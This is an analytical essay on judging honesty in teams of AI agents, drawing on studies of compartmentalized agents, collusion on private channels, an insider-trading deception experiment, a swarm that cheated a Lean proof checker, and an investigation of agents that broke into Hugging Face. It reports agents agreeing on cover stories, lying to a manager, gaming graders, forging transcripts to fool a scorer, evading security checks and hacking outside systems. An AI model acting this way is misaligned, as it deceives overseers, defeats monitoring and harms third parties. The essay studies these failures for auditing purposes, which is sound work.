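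An assessor has to establish ignorance separately for each fact. Reagan, for example, may have been ignorant of the diversion but not of the arms shipments, so it would be too simple to call him just a sincere spokesperson. In November 1986, Poindexter gave senior officials a false account of shipments made the year before. The Independent Counsel concluded that virtually everyone who heard it, including Reagan, had reason to believe it was wrong, yet nobody corrected Poindexter.

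Poindexter's testimony is also weak evidence by itself. He protected Reagan before Congress by taking responsibility for the diversion. When he later stood trial for obstructing Congress and making false statements to it, he argued that the president had approved his actions. The accounts don't strictly conflict, because the charges did not concern the diversion itself, but each served his purpose at the time. A jury convicted him in 1990, and an appeals court overturned the convictions the next year.

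Records made at the time are harder to adapt to a later purpose. Poindexter had set up a private channel on the White House computer system so he and North could exchange messages without other staff screening them. As the affair became public, the two men deleted more than 5,700 messages, but investigators recovered copies from backup tapes. The equivalent for a team of agents is a record of who created a channel or removed a recipient from it.

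### Honest reasons for compartments

A designer can have good reasons to keep information from an agent:

- **Privacy.** An agent that handles injury claims may need customers' medical records. The spokesperson agent talks to strangers and has no use for them.
- **Security.** An agent that reads emails from outsiders may receive one with hidden instructions. It can't reveal a password that it has never seen.
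- **Limited context.** A model can read only so much at once, and agents with narrower tasks can specialize.
- **Independent review.** An agent that checks a test result may do so more carefully if it doesn't know what the first agent concluded.

The prosecutors in Poindexter's case are a human example of the last reason. Congress had granted him immunity for his testimony, so nobody could use it against him in a criminal trial. The prosecutor's office therefore adopted procedures to keep its staff from learning what he said. It also sealed evidence with the court before he testified, so that the judge had a record of what witnesses had said before they could have heard his testimony. Two lawyers who joined the office later had not followed these procedures, but the judge questioned them and found that they had learned nothing significant.

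These prosecutors deliberately kept themselves ignorant, but they could explain their purpose openly, and an outsider could check whether they had kept to it. An honest compartment can still fail at its purpose. This one did not save the case, because Poindexter's objection that the prosecution had used his immunized testimony eventually succeeded on appeal.

Deliberate ignorance can be justified. *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009) argues that defence lawyers, and doctors who treat pain, may be right to avoid learning whether their clients and patients are telling the truth. On this view, people who contrive their ignorance are culpable only if their decision to remain ignorant is unjustified. This excuses the lawyer but not a drug courier who avoids looking in the suitcase.

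It is hard to justify keeping a battery manufacturer's spokesperson agent ignorant of battery leaks in this way, because a customer who asks whether a battery is safe expects the manufacturer to have checked. A defence lawyer's audience, by contrast, knows that she is not vouching for her client's innocence.

### Ordinary compartments that cause harm

A compartment created for an honest reason can still do harm. Shen, Zhu and colleagues compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (April 2026, since revised), the source of the simulated consultancy described earlier. In ten tasks, the consultancy had to write business proposals for situations modelled on US enforcement actions. In the other two, a software team had to build a news recommender and a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for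 sepsis. Across the experiments, the researchers used five models: Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini.

AI graders scored the proposals from 1 to 7 against a rubric adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published specification of how its models should behave. With Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Some of this gap arose because single agents refused more requests and refusals received the highest score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points.

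The human raters also scored the teams lower, without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written each of the 74 proposals. Leaving out the 14 refusals in that sample barely changed the result. However, only one person rated each proposal, so the study can't show how often two raters would have agreed.

One client was a bank that wanted higher profits from loans to its most lucrative customers, many of them poor or from minority communities. An agent working alone refused to help exploit them and proposed a financial wellness programme. A team of agents proposed using low-income postcodes to find customers for loans designed to be refinanced every 18 months. When some agents raised ethical concerns, the team responded by adding a plan for documents that would help defend the bank against regulators.

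Shen and colleagues identify compartmentalization as one cause. Agents that worked on financial projections or market research did not see the ethical problems that others had raised. Agents also stopped emailing colleagues who refused to take part, which made the agent that wrote the proposal less likely to refuse the request. This is the closest the experiment comes to contrived ignorance, but nothing in the paper suggests that the agents did this to deny knowledge later.

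The software team provides an example of a false statement. One agent wrote in the news recommender's documentation that the system would minimize the spread of misinformation. Another agent wrote code that ranked articles by

0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence,

with the highest result first. Articles that the system judged most likely to be misinformation therefore rose to the top, and they made up 88% of its 50 recommendations. A single agent given the same task multiplied each article's expected engagement by

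1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk,

which pushed suspect articles down the list. Its share of misinformation was 20%, still well above the 5% limit in the task.

Shen and colleagues say that neither of the two agents on the team could see the other's work, but also that all the coding agents had access to one shared codebase. If both statements are accurate, the agent that wrote the documentation could have opened the ranking code but had no instruction to do so. The compartment would then have depended on how the team divided its attention, and an assessor who checked only access permissions would have missed it.

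Reviews by other agents did not solve the problem. The coding agents needed a colleague's approval for their work, but reviewers tended to run existing tests without checking for conflicts with what they had built themselves. In one run, an agent that had received no instructions about misinformation devised a strategy that maximized it. The reviewer approved the strategy despite having written a more balanced ranking algorithm. Reorganizing the consultancy didn't help much either. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions with different structures, sizes and roles, and found that the agents' prompts mattered more than the structure.

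Changing the model had a larger effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, working as a team lowered the consultancy's ethics score by 0.48 with Opus 4.1 but by only about 0.05 with Opus 4.5.

This experiment measures adherence to a behaviour specification, not honesty, and nobody in it contrived the ignorance. The researchers copied the consultancy's roles from common designs, and the software team's project manager agent divided up the coding so that agents could work in parallel. So a harmful result from a compartment is poor evidence that anyone wanted the harm.

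### Five tests for a compartment

An assessor needs evidence about whatever rule, permission or task sheet kept the information from the spokesperson agent. Five questions can help.

**Who drew the boundary, and when?** A boundary drawn before anyone suspected a danger can't have been meant to hide it. The assessor should compare the version history of the task sheets, prompts and permissions with the date of the first warning sign. But someone can also keep an old boundary in place to hide a danger discovered later. General Motors' departments, for example, were an ordinary division of work only until some of the staff understood the danger.

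One test is whether whoever set up the compartment knew or suspected what it would hide. The best evidence is messages written at the time, though few people state their purpose as bluntly as Poindexter did when he told Congress, in a clip broadcast by The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour, "Our objective here all along was to withhold information." Without such messages, the assessor can compare what the compartment hides with its stated purpose. For example, a privacy filter is expected to remove customers' names, but it needs an explanation if it also removes every mention of burns.

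A compartment that lets no warnings through may be a sign of contrived ignorance, because an ordinary compartment can usually pass on a warning without exposing the information it protects. For example, the heat agent could report that two batteries leaked without revealing anything about a customer. But the lack of a route for warnings may only be an oversight, and a route is of little use if the recipients ignore the warnings, as some of Shen and colleagues' agents did.

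**Does anyone profit from the gap?** This is the weakest test because almost any mistake in a product's favour helps its manufacturer. The test is more informative when someone gains from the ignorance itself, for instance because the penalty for a false safety claim is lower if the company didn't know it was false. Kirfel and colleagues also report that people assign less blame for chosen ignorance when the missing information would have been expensive to get. That excuse is weak for an operator who could have read the log for a few cents.

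**Would it survive disclosure?** A privacy filter still works if everyone knows about it, but an arrangement for deniability usually stops working once the people it was meant to fool find out. Poindexter, for example, testified that he had hoped the Iran-Contra diversion would not leak. Security compartments are a partial exception because an operator may have good reason not to publish how they work, so the assessor can ask instead whether the operator would explain them to an independent auditor.

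### The same wiring with two histories

Suppose two manufacturers run copies of the original battery team, with the same 45 °C limit on the heat agent's task sheet. At both, the heat agent's report form has no space for anything beyond that limit, and the team gives a customer the same false assurance.

At the first manufacturer, a test engineer copied the 45 °C limit from the battery's published operating range. She did this two years before the fast charger existed, when no battery had leaked. She kept the report form short to save space in the summary agent's context. When the manufacturer released the charger, nobody thought to revise the task sheet.

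At the second manufacturer, the task sheet used to cover temperatures up to 60 °C, and the form had a line for other observations. Then a customer returned a battery that had leaked at 50 °C. A product manager wrote to a colleague that he didn't want leaks above 45 °C in any report that a regulator might request. He lowered the temperature limit on the task sheet and deleted the line for other observations from the form.

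| Test | Limit copied by the engineer | Limit lowered by the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Who drew the boundary, and when | The engineer, before anyone knew of a leak | The manager, after the first leak |
| What they expected it to hide | Nothing important | More leaks |
| Could a warning cross it | No, because the form has no space for one | No, because the manager removed the space |
| Does anyone profit from the gap | The manufacturer may sell more batteries | The manufacturer may sell more batteries, and the manager can deny knowing of further leaks |
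| Would it survive disclosure | The engineer could have explained it openly, though someone might have suggested a wider range | No, because it was meant to keep the leaks from a regulator |

The systems differ in their histories, so an assessor who examined only the running systems could not tell them apart. Questioning the agents would not help, because none of them has a record of why the limit is 45 °C. The assessor needs the old versions of the task sheet and the manager's messages.

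The first manufacturer made an error, perhaps a careless one, since it released a fast charger without checking whether its heat tests were still adequate. At the second, the manager used sincere agents to deceive customers. This resembles the scheme in Hyska's objection, in which an executive keeps a spokesperson away from the test results. If the manager had authority over safety statements, believed an assurance like this one would be false and expected the agent to give it, the manufacturer lied. If he only suspected a wider problem and made sure he would never find out, the charge of lying is weaker, but he is still to blame for arranging the ignorance.

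An innocent boundary can also become a contrived one without any change to the system. Suppose that a year after the engineer copied the limit, a warranty clerk at the first manufacturer emails a manager about a battery that leaked at 50 °C, and the manager leaves the task sheet as it is. He may have been busy. If he asked the test department for its results above 45 °C and got no reply, he was trying to find out. But if he asked the clerk to stop sending such emails, he had begun to contrive his ignorance.

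## Telling hidden coordination from division of labor

Suppose the battery team's heat agent tells the summary agent about the leaks, and the two agree to leave the leaks out of the page because the battery is about to go on sale. The spokesperson agent then gives a customer the same false assurance as before. This is hidden coordination, in which agents act together and conceal it from people entitled to know. From the outside it can look like ordinary division of labour, because in both cases the agents rely on one another's work and none of them sees everything.

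### Three signs of hidden coordination

An assessor can ask whether the people entitled to know the joint plan had access to it, why the agents' accounts match, and whether the agents behave differently when someone is watching.

The operator is entitled to know about any plan its agents make, and so is an auditor with a right to inspect the team, but customers are entitled to less. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lets operators restrict what Claude does for users, but doesn't let them use Claude to deceive users or to withhold information in ways that damage users' interests. By that standard, the manufacturer may keep the agents' messages private, but it may not hide the leaks from a customer who asks about safety. The assessor should therefore say from whom the agents hid the plan. If a manager had ordered the silence, the plan would be hidden from the customer but not from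 the operator.

Agents can give matching accounts without coordinating. Two honest agents that read the same thermometer will report the same temperature. If both report the same wrong temperature, they may have agreed on it or copied it from the same faulty file. Copies of one model can even invent the same excuse without communicating. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misalignment might be correlated across instances.

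The assessor can test for this by restoring each agent's context to the moment before the agents talked and questioning each one separately. Suppose three agents gave the customer the same false excuse. If each gives that excuse in 10% of reruns, all three would choose it independently only 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time, so they probably agreed on it. If each gives it in 70% of reruns, the figure is 0.7³ ≈ 34%, and the match is weak evidence of an agreement. True accounts don't rule out collusion either, because colluders can mislead people using only true statements.

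Agents that merely divide up their work have little reason to change how they do it when the operator reads their messages. They may double-check more, as people do. But if they stop mentioning the leaks, or move the discussion to another channel, they are probably hiding something. A lack of change is weaker evidence that they are only dividing up work, since agents may not expect the reader to object or may not believe that anyone is reading.

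### Measuring coordination

Researchers can detect coordination statistically, without reading the agents' messages. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looks for synergy, which is information that several agents' actions provide together but not separately. For example, if a stairwell lamp is on only when exactly one of its two switches is up, you can work out whether it is on from the positions of both switches, but knowing only one doesn't help you predict it.

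For two agents i and j, Riedl divides up the information that their current actions give about what both will do next:

I = Uᵢ + Uⱼ + R + S.

Here I is the total, Uᵢ and Uⱼ are the parts that only one agent's action provides, R is the redundant part that either action provides alone, and S is the synergy. For the lamp, the total is one bit, and all of it is synergy.

Riedl tested groups of ten agents in a game where each agent picked a number every round and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, did not know how many others were playing, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all reacted the same way, the total would swing back and forth past the target, so they had to find different roles.

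He ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules, the second also gave each agent a persona, and the third also told agents to think about what the others might do. To rule out coincidence, he compared the results with shuffled data. One shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess. Another shifted each agent's guesses in time, which preserved the agent's own pattern but broke its alignment with the others. Synergy was above chance with all three prompts, but only the groups told to think about the others developed stable roles that served the common goal.

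These agents coordinated without exchanging a message and had nothing to hide. Riedl's measure can't detect concealment because it uses only what the agents did and when, not what anyone told the operator. Two teams that take identical actions get the same score, even if one posted its plan on the operator's dashboard and the other kept it secret.

The measure might also miss a shared cover story. If three agents give the same false answer, any one answer is enough to predict the other two, so the information is redundant rather than synergistic. The measure is better suited to studying many groups than to accusing a single one. On one of Riedl's tests, only about 3.5% of individual experiments passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the pooled result was very strong.

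### Adding a private channel

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, come closer to testing for concealment. They gave teams of agents a shared goal, such as assigning software tasks or transferring hospital patients, and then opened a private channel between two of the agents. They call a coalition of agents collusive if its choices cost the team at least some amount Δ > 0:

F(x*) − F(x_S, x_−S) ≥ Δ,

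where F scores the team's official goal, x* is the outcome of normal operation, x_S stands for the coalition's choices, and x_−S for everyone else's. Nakamura and colleagues also measured whether the coalition's members came closer to their own best results than the other agents did, which they call coalition advantage.

The formula doesn't include secrecy or intent, so two agents that made the same honest mistake could satisfy it. Two exchanges on the private channel show why this omission matters. In one, an agent with no instruction to collude claimed a poster task and suggested that its partner take something else to avoid duplicating work, which is a division of labour. In the other, an agent that the researchers had told to favour the pair proposed that the two of them steer the others toward the heavy poster work and keep the easier jobs. An assessor who only counted private messages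 would treat the two exchanges alike.

Nakamura and colleagues offer thin evidence for their claim that most models tend to collude on a private channel even without instructions. Coalition advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, but if the channel made no difference and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise in 11 or more about a third of the time. When the researchers told the pair to maximize its own reward, coalition advantage rose in 15 models, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

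Agents' messages often didn't match their actions. An AI judge that read the conversations found a clear increase in collusive talk in only 2 of the 19 models without instructions to collude. Some agents with such instructions planned to collude but then acted normally. The team's overall result can also be misleading. In the hospital task, some coalitions had instructions to benefit themselves without lowering the team's total score. When such a coalition included the agent that controlled shared resources, the team did about as well as an honest one.

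Auditing the private channel significantly reduced collusion. But Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having another way to talk. Giving the same two agents an extra channel that everyone could read would be a useful comparison.

### Three agents and an insider tip

In *When Agents Collude* (October 2026), Onyame, Zhou and colleagues tested whether teams of AI agents hide wrongdoing more than single agents do. The agents manage investments for a fictional firm called WhiteStone. Public analysis recommends holding a company's stock, but a colleague passes on a secret tip that the company is about to merge. An agent that buys the stock must report its reasons to a manager, Amy. If the report hides the tip, Amy later asks whether the agent knew about the merger in advance.

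Onyame and colleagues tested both single agents, which did everything themselves, and teams. In the teams, an information agent called Maya passed what she had learned to a strategy agent, Noah, who made a recommendation to a decision agent, Elena. Elena decided whether to trade and wrote the report. The experiment used seven open-weight models, four system prompts and five kinds of pressure, with 100 trials for each combination, giving 14,000 single-agent runs and 14,000 team runs.

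| | Single agents | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an insider trade | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Runs with a trade and deception that continued under questioning | 31.0% | 62.2% |
| Share of trades followed by such deception | about 88% | about 91% |

The last row is the second divided by the first. Sustained deception doubled mainly because teams made more bad trades, not because they lied much more often about each one. If teams had traded as often as they did but deceived Amy at the single agents' rate, sustained deception would still have reached

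0.682 × 0.876 ≈ 59.7%

of runs. More trading therefore accounts for about 29 of the 31 percentage points.

Onyame and colleagues interpret their findings as evidence of group-level strategic deception. The results fit that interpretation, but they also fit an explanation without hidden coordination. Elena may find it easier to use a tip when it reaches her as a colleague's recommendation, just as agents in the simulated consultancy dropped ethical concerns that lay outside their own tasks. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the team runs introduced separate roles and messages at the same time.

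The transcripts are better evidence of hidden coordination. In one run with Google's Gemma 3 27B, Maya and Noah privately urged the team to deny everything and not to mention their source. Noah and Elena then each told Amy that they had known nothing in advance. In another run, with a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Maya proposed saying that the team had traded only after the merger became public. She and Elena then told Amy this in almost the same words. Amy was entitled to know how the team had decided, and the accounts matched because the agents had agreed on them. The DeepSeek team's story also contradicted Elena's earlier report, which had mentioned a merger "rumor".

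These are selected examples, and Onyame and colleagues don't say how many teams agreed on a story first. Their figures for deception include answers that evaded Amy's question, so not every case was a lie. The automated judge that classified the runs seems reliable, since a human checker agreed with it on every judgment in a sample of 700 runs. But all seven models are now old, and the task uses a single invented scenario.

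One prompt told the agents to be ruthless and encouraged them to cheat, lie and break laws, so deception under that prompt was partly obedience. But teams still deceived more than single agents when the prompt told them to be honest and never to trade on inside information. Under that prompt, the rate of sustained deception was 37% for teams and 7% for single agents.

Pressure also affected the results. When missing the profit target could mean layoffs, closure of the operation and deletion of the agent, teams traded on the tip in 95.6% of runs and single agents in 41.5%. In a smaller test with Llama 3.1 8B under this pressure, replacing the chain of handoffs with a shared discussion among all three agents made little difference. The rate of sustained deception was 85% with handoffs and 78% with discussion, compared with 24% for a single agent.

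Two of the five kinds of pressure provide a rough test of whether agents behave differently when watched. In one, the colleague with the tip warned that regulators were examining every trade. In the other, agents learned that detection was unlikely. Single agents traded in 22.1% of runs after the warning and 45.4% when detection seemed unlikely, while teams traded in 61.5% and 67.5%. About nine in ten trades led to a deceptive report for both single agents and teams, with or without the warning.

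This test alone does not show that the teams had little to hide, because teams can persist with a hidden plan even when they know that detection is likely. The warning also concerned regulators who examined trades, not a manager who read the agents' private messages. A better test would tell the agents that Amy could read all their messages to one another, then check whether they still discussed a cover story.

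### Training agents to be honest

Onyame and colleagues also tried to reduce the deception by fine-tuning the models on 10,000 examples of honest behaviour, such as disclosing a harmful instruction or admitting an earlier lie. None of the examples involved insider trading, but sustained deception by teams still fell from 62% to 30% of runs. Much of the improvement again came from teams trading less often, with trades falling from 68% to 37% of runs. When teams did trade, they still kept up the deception about 81% of the time.

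A further stage of training, which completes a method called PACT, worked better. The smaller model in each family first learned from the honesty examples and then served as a fixed teacher. The student model wrote its own answers, and at each step the training compared its probabilities for the next token with the teacher's. The training then adjusted the student to reduce

D = Σᵥ p(v) · log[p(v) / q(v)],

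where p(v) is the student's probability for token v, q(v) is the teacher's, and the sum covers every possible token. D is zero when the two models agree. It is large when the student favours tokens that the teacher considers unlikely, so the student learns to avoid continuations that the honest teacher would probably not write. The student practises on its own answers, including its mistakes, and not just on model answers that somebody else has written.

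PACT reduced sustained deception to 15% of runs for teams and 6% for single agents. The trades that still occurred were also less likely to lead to sustained deception. For teams under threat of closure, that likelihood fell from about 90% to just over 60%. In one transcript from after the training, Maya and Noah privately rejected a denial as dishonest, and the team admitted to Amy that it had received confidential information.

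For Llama 3.1 8B under the threat of closure, PACT reduced sustained deception by teams to 7%, while nearly doubling the number of honesty examples reduced it only from 28% to 26%. On tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, the largest drop for any model with PACT was about three percentage points.

The paper's abstract reports a fall from 80% to 3% for teams under the threat of closure, but those teams also had the prompt that demanded honesty. With a neutral prompt and the same threat, the rate after PACT was still 35%. The paper also claims that PACT improved on ordinary honesty training for every model, both alone and in teams, but its own figures show that the smaller DeepSeek model's rate in teams rose from 10.8% to 11.7%. Designers have good reason to use such training, but an assessor still has to check what a trained team did in a particular case.

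### Cheating through open channels

Agents can also coordinate a deception in the open. In September 2026, Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, a study of 100 agents running on its Gemini 3.1 Pro model. Kumari's *Can AI agents police each other?* (2026) reports that the agents had to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages, file bug reports and read accepted proofs in a shared library. Their instructions told them not to cheat.

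The agents had proved 37 statements properly when one of them, prover-theta, found a flaw in the automatic checks. Lean lets users redefine mathematical symbols, so the agent could make a difficult statement trivial to prove by changing what it meant. The system put accepted proofs in the library, where other agents could copy the trick, and agents also shared it in direct messages. The cheating spread over about 27 minutes, and the agents used it to claim the remaining 34 statements. The first accepted proof of a statement locked it for everyone else, so agents that kept working honestly risked losing credit to those that cheated.

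Kumari gives the following breakdown of the agents:

- 9% exploited the flaw from the start;
- 5% began honestly and then joined in;
- 24% became whistleblowers;
- 62% remained unaware of the flaw.

The whistleblowers used the same channels as the cheats, and nobody had told them to report the cheating. An agent called prover-beta lost a difficult problem, found the altered symbols in the library, warned others by direct message and filed bug reports. Another, prover-rho, confirmed the flaw for itself and raised it on the public board.

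Most of the coordination was therefore less hidden than the WhiteStone agents' cover story, and anyone who opened the library could see the trick. But a false proof could mislead someone who looked only at the list of solved problems, so an assessor who finds that agents coordinated openly still has to check whether their submissions were deceptive.

Open channels also did not ensure that anyone paid attention. Most agents never learned of the flaw, and no human monitored the bug reports as they came in. The whistleblowers outnumbered the cheats but had no power to remove a false proof or reopen a problem. If the battery team's drop agent saw the plan to hide the leaks and reported it to an inbox that nobody read, the customer would still get the false assurance. The manufacturer would have little basis for claiming afterwards that the agents had hidden the plan from it.

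The Indian Express quotes the paper's argument that agents without legitimate channels will set up unmonitored ones. It contrasts the experiment with the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on another company through improvised side channels. The paper recommends giving agents attractive channels that people can monitor and audit. This seems sensible because messages in a known place are easier to check. But a case study of agents with open channels can't show that such channels prevent secret ones, or that the 24% would have spoken up if the cheats had organized in private.

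## Investigating when the agents' own records may be false

Investigators of hidden coordination depend on records that the agents may have falsified. They faced this problem after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI's offices to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI published its own technical report in August, on the same day as theirs.

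### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Each had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's testing, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

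On July 8, an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages for other agents in a shared software store and asked for help. Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, the records of their actions, and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags.

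Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so they could get it to pass them. They had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, including about 60 for whom this was the main motive. About 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' attempts. The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail. OpenAI puts more weight on the theft of solutions, and Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. The difference matters to an assessor because an agent can steal an answer without deceiving anyone, but these agents wanted the scorer to accept a false account of how they had got theirs.

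A few agents held back. One recognized that another agent had uploaded malicious datasets, and it stayed out of the attack. Another kept using stolen credentials but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third had found a way to send email and asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. It obeyed when another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). The agent that objected probably took part in the attack anyway.

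Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting humans, and none did. Some thought it was not their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. Whistleblowers were far more common in Google DeepMind's experiment, where agents could file bug reports. The models and tasks differed, but the lack of an obvious reporting channel may explain part of the contrast.

### What they concealed, and from whom

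The agents mostly wanted to deceive the scorer they imagined. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Some learned to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another. Agents that had already seen a calculated flag called themselves "poisoned", because their transcripts recorded it, and they looked for ways to erase the evidence. The investigators found no agent that succeeded in erasing it.

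Agents also often planned how to get past automated security checks at Hugging Face and OpenAI, but they rarely planned to hide anything from people. In one of the clearest exceptions, an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described it as temporary network diagnostics.

The message board met one criterion for hidden coordination, because OpenAI was entitled to know about it, but the agents made little effort to conceal it from OpenAI's staff. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its staff had noticed agents using an earlier board in May and June. The leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not recognize its significance.

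### Whether the agents lied

The agents on the board were an AI organization, as Shen and colleagues use the term. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Other agents recruited volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteers' own tasks. Agents could claim a job, ask others to wait, or veto a plan, though some agents ignored these rules.

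However, the organization was loose. Nobody had set it up, agents joined by finding the board, and neither report describes a spokesperson who could commit the whole group to a statement.

The agents made most of their assertions to one another. They shared ideas, results and stolen credentials, apparently in good faith. One agent accidentally posted under another's name and then disclosed the mistake.

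The forged entries the investigators found in the transcripts were tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". Nobody was presenting that output as true, so on Marsili's definition it was not an assertion. If an agent had used the same method to fake a legitimate success, it would have planted false evidence, as the car seller did when she disconnected the brake warning light. That would have been attempted deception, even though no scorer was reading the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues did not carefully examine the agents' final submissions, and they think some outside process stopped many agents before they submitted anything.

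The description of the malicious code change is the best candidate for a lie, because it was an explicit statement that people at Hugging Face could read and it disguised the code's purpose. An AI system that reviewed the case reported that other agents on the board had approved the change, but this doesn't show that they approved the false description.

The claim that "the agents lied" is therefore too broad. If AI agents can assert and believe things, the few that wrote false descriptions probably lied, but the evidence doesn't establish that the collective did. The collective prepared to deceive a scorer, in a project where at least a dozen agents developed methods of forgery and nearly a hundred copied them. Hundreds of other agents joined the break-in, which was seriously wrong but didn't amount to lying.

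### Forged and missing records

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained successful forgeries. Wijk and colleagues found only small forgeries that were easy to spot, but they could not rule out having missed better ones. An earlier search for deception had overlooked the forgeries, and the investigators learned of them only on their third visit to OpenAI. Even the later search missed some known cases.

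OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is compatible with the investigators' finding if those logs are separate from the transcripts that OpenAI handed over, but neither report makes clear whether they are. An assessor who is told that "the logs" are intact should ask which logs the claim covers.

The investigators also had to find out whether they had all the relevant transcripts. OpenAI first gave them about 285 selected transcripts, which covered only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. It later supplied about 1,200 found by a simple search for agents that had used the board, though some were duplicates. To test the combined set, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages from the board at random and had an AI agent look for the author of each. It found the exact action that produced 93 of them and a likely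 author for six more.

Suppose all 99 matches were correct. If 5% of the board's messages had come from agents outside the set, the chance of finding at most one such message in the sample would have been only

0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 3.7%.

The agents in the set therefore probably wrote more than 95% of the messages. But many transcripts had gaps, so the investigators estimate that they had records of only a little over 90% of the activity.

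### Relying on a model under suspicion

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators could not read them all. They used agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, although about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The rest had run on an unreleased research model.

These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. One invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The one that summarized the malicious code change did not make clear that the change was deceptive, and a second agent suggested that even that summary overstated the problem.

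Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. This weakens their finding that agents rarely planned to deceive humans, because a lenient or dishonest model would have produced the same result. But they could not have covered so much material in the time they had without AI help. Future investigators could plant forgeries in copies of some transcripts and count how many the analysis agents report. They could also repeat important searches with another company's model.

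### Access on the company's terms

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and almost everything they read dated from July 7 or later. The investigation therefore excluded most of the message boards that agents had used during training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes how narrow the period was.

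OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had wanted outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, search their training data and interview staff. The investigators spoke with nine researchers at OpenAI but could not run the research model, which OpenAI said it had also made inaccessible to its own researchers. How training had produced the behaviour was outside the investigation's scope.

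The investigation's independence is open to question because OpenAI, which may have to answer for its agents' conduct, decided what the investigators could see and publish. But OpenAI gave access voluntarily, and companies may stop inviting investigators if doing so harms them too much. Wijk and colleagues admit that this concern influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They nevertheless stand by their conclusions and state that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those they note.

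Readers can't tell which decisions the concern affected, so the reply doesn't fully answer the complaint. But OpenAI supplied more data when the investigators asked for it, and the investigators disagreed with OpenAI about what the agents wanted. Their report is much better evidence than a company's account alone, but it can't show that nothing important happened outside the agreed period.

### An order of trust

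Neither report ranks the kinds of evidence, but the incident suggests an order that starts with the evidence agents would find hardest to falsify.

1. **Records that agents cannot write to.** An example is a log that a separate computer keeps. The assessor has to check that the agents really had no access at any time. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, but by July 19 agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it, so they might have changed it first. A secure log can also faithfully record a forged result, and it can have gaps. In July, system restarts erased parts of many transcripts.

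2. **Logs of outside systems.** Hugging Face's records helped to identify the attacker. The company had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files, and the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its own investigation. However, an outside log covers only what reached that system and reveals little about motives. It can point to the wrong culprit if agents use stolen credentials, as these did, and agents that break into a system may be able to alter its logs.

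3. **Agents questioned separately.** The investigators could not restore and question agents that ran on the research model. Where an assessor can do this, copies of one model may still give matching false answers independently, and a restored agent may sincerely repeat a forged result from its own context. It may also have forgotten what it did. After a restart, one agent on the board saw messages that it had written but did not remember sending.

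4. **Reasoning traces.** These are the notes a model writes while it works out what to do. In July they were the best evidence of motive, because the agents openly discussed forging transcripts and seemed to assume that the scorer would not read their reasoning. They rank below separate questioning because an assessor can't repeat or vary the question that produced them. An agent that expects someone to read its reasoning may also write it for that reader. Even honest traces can be hard to interpret, and the investigators were unsure what some of them meant.

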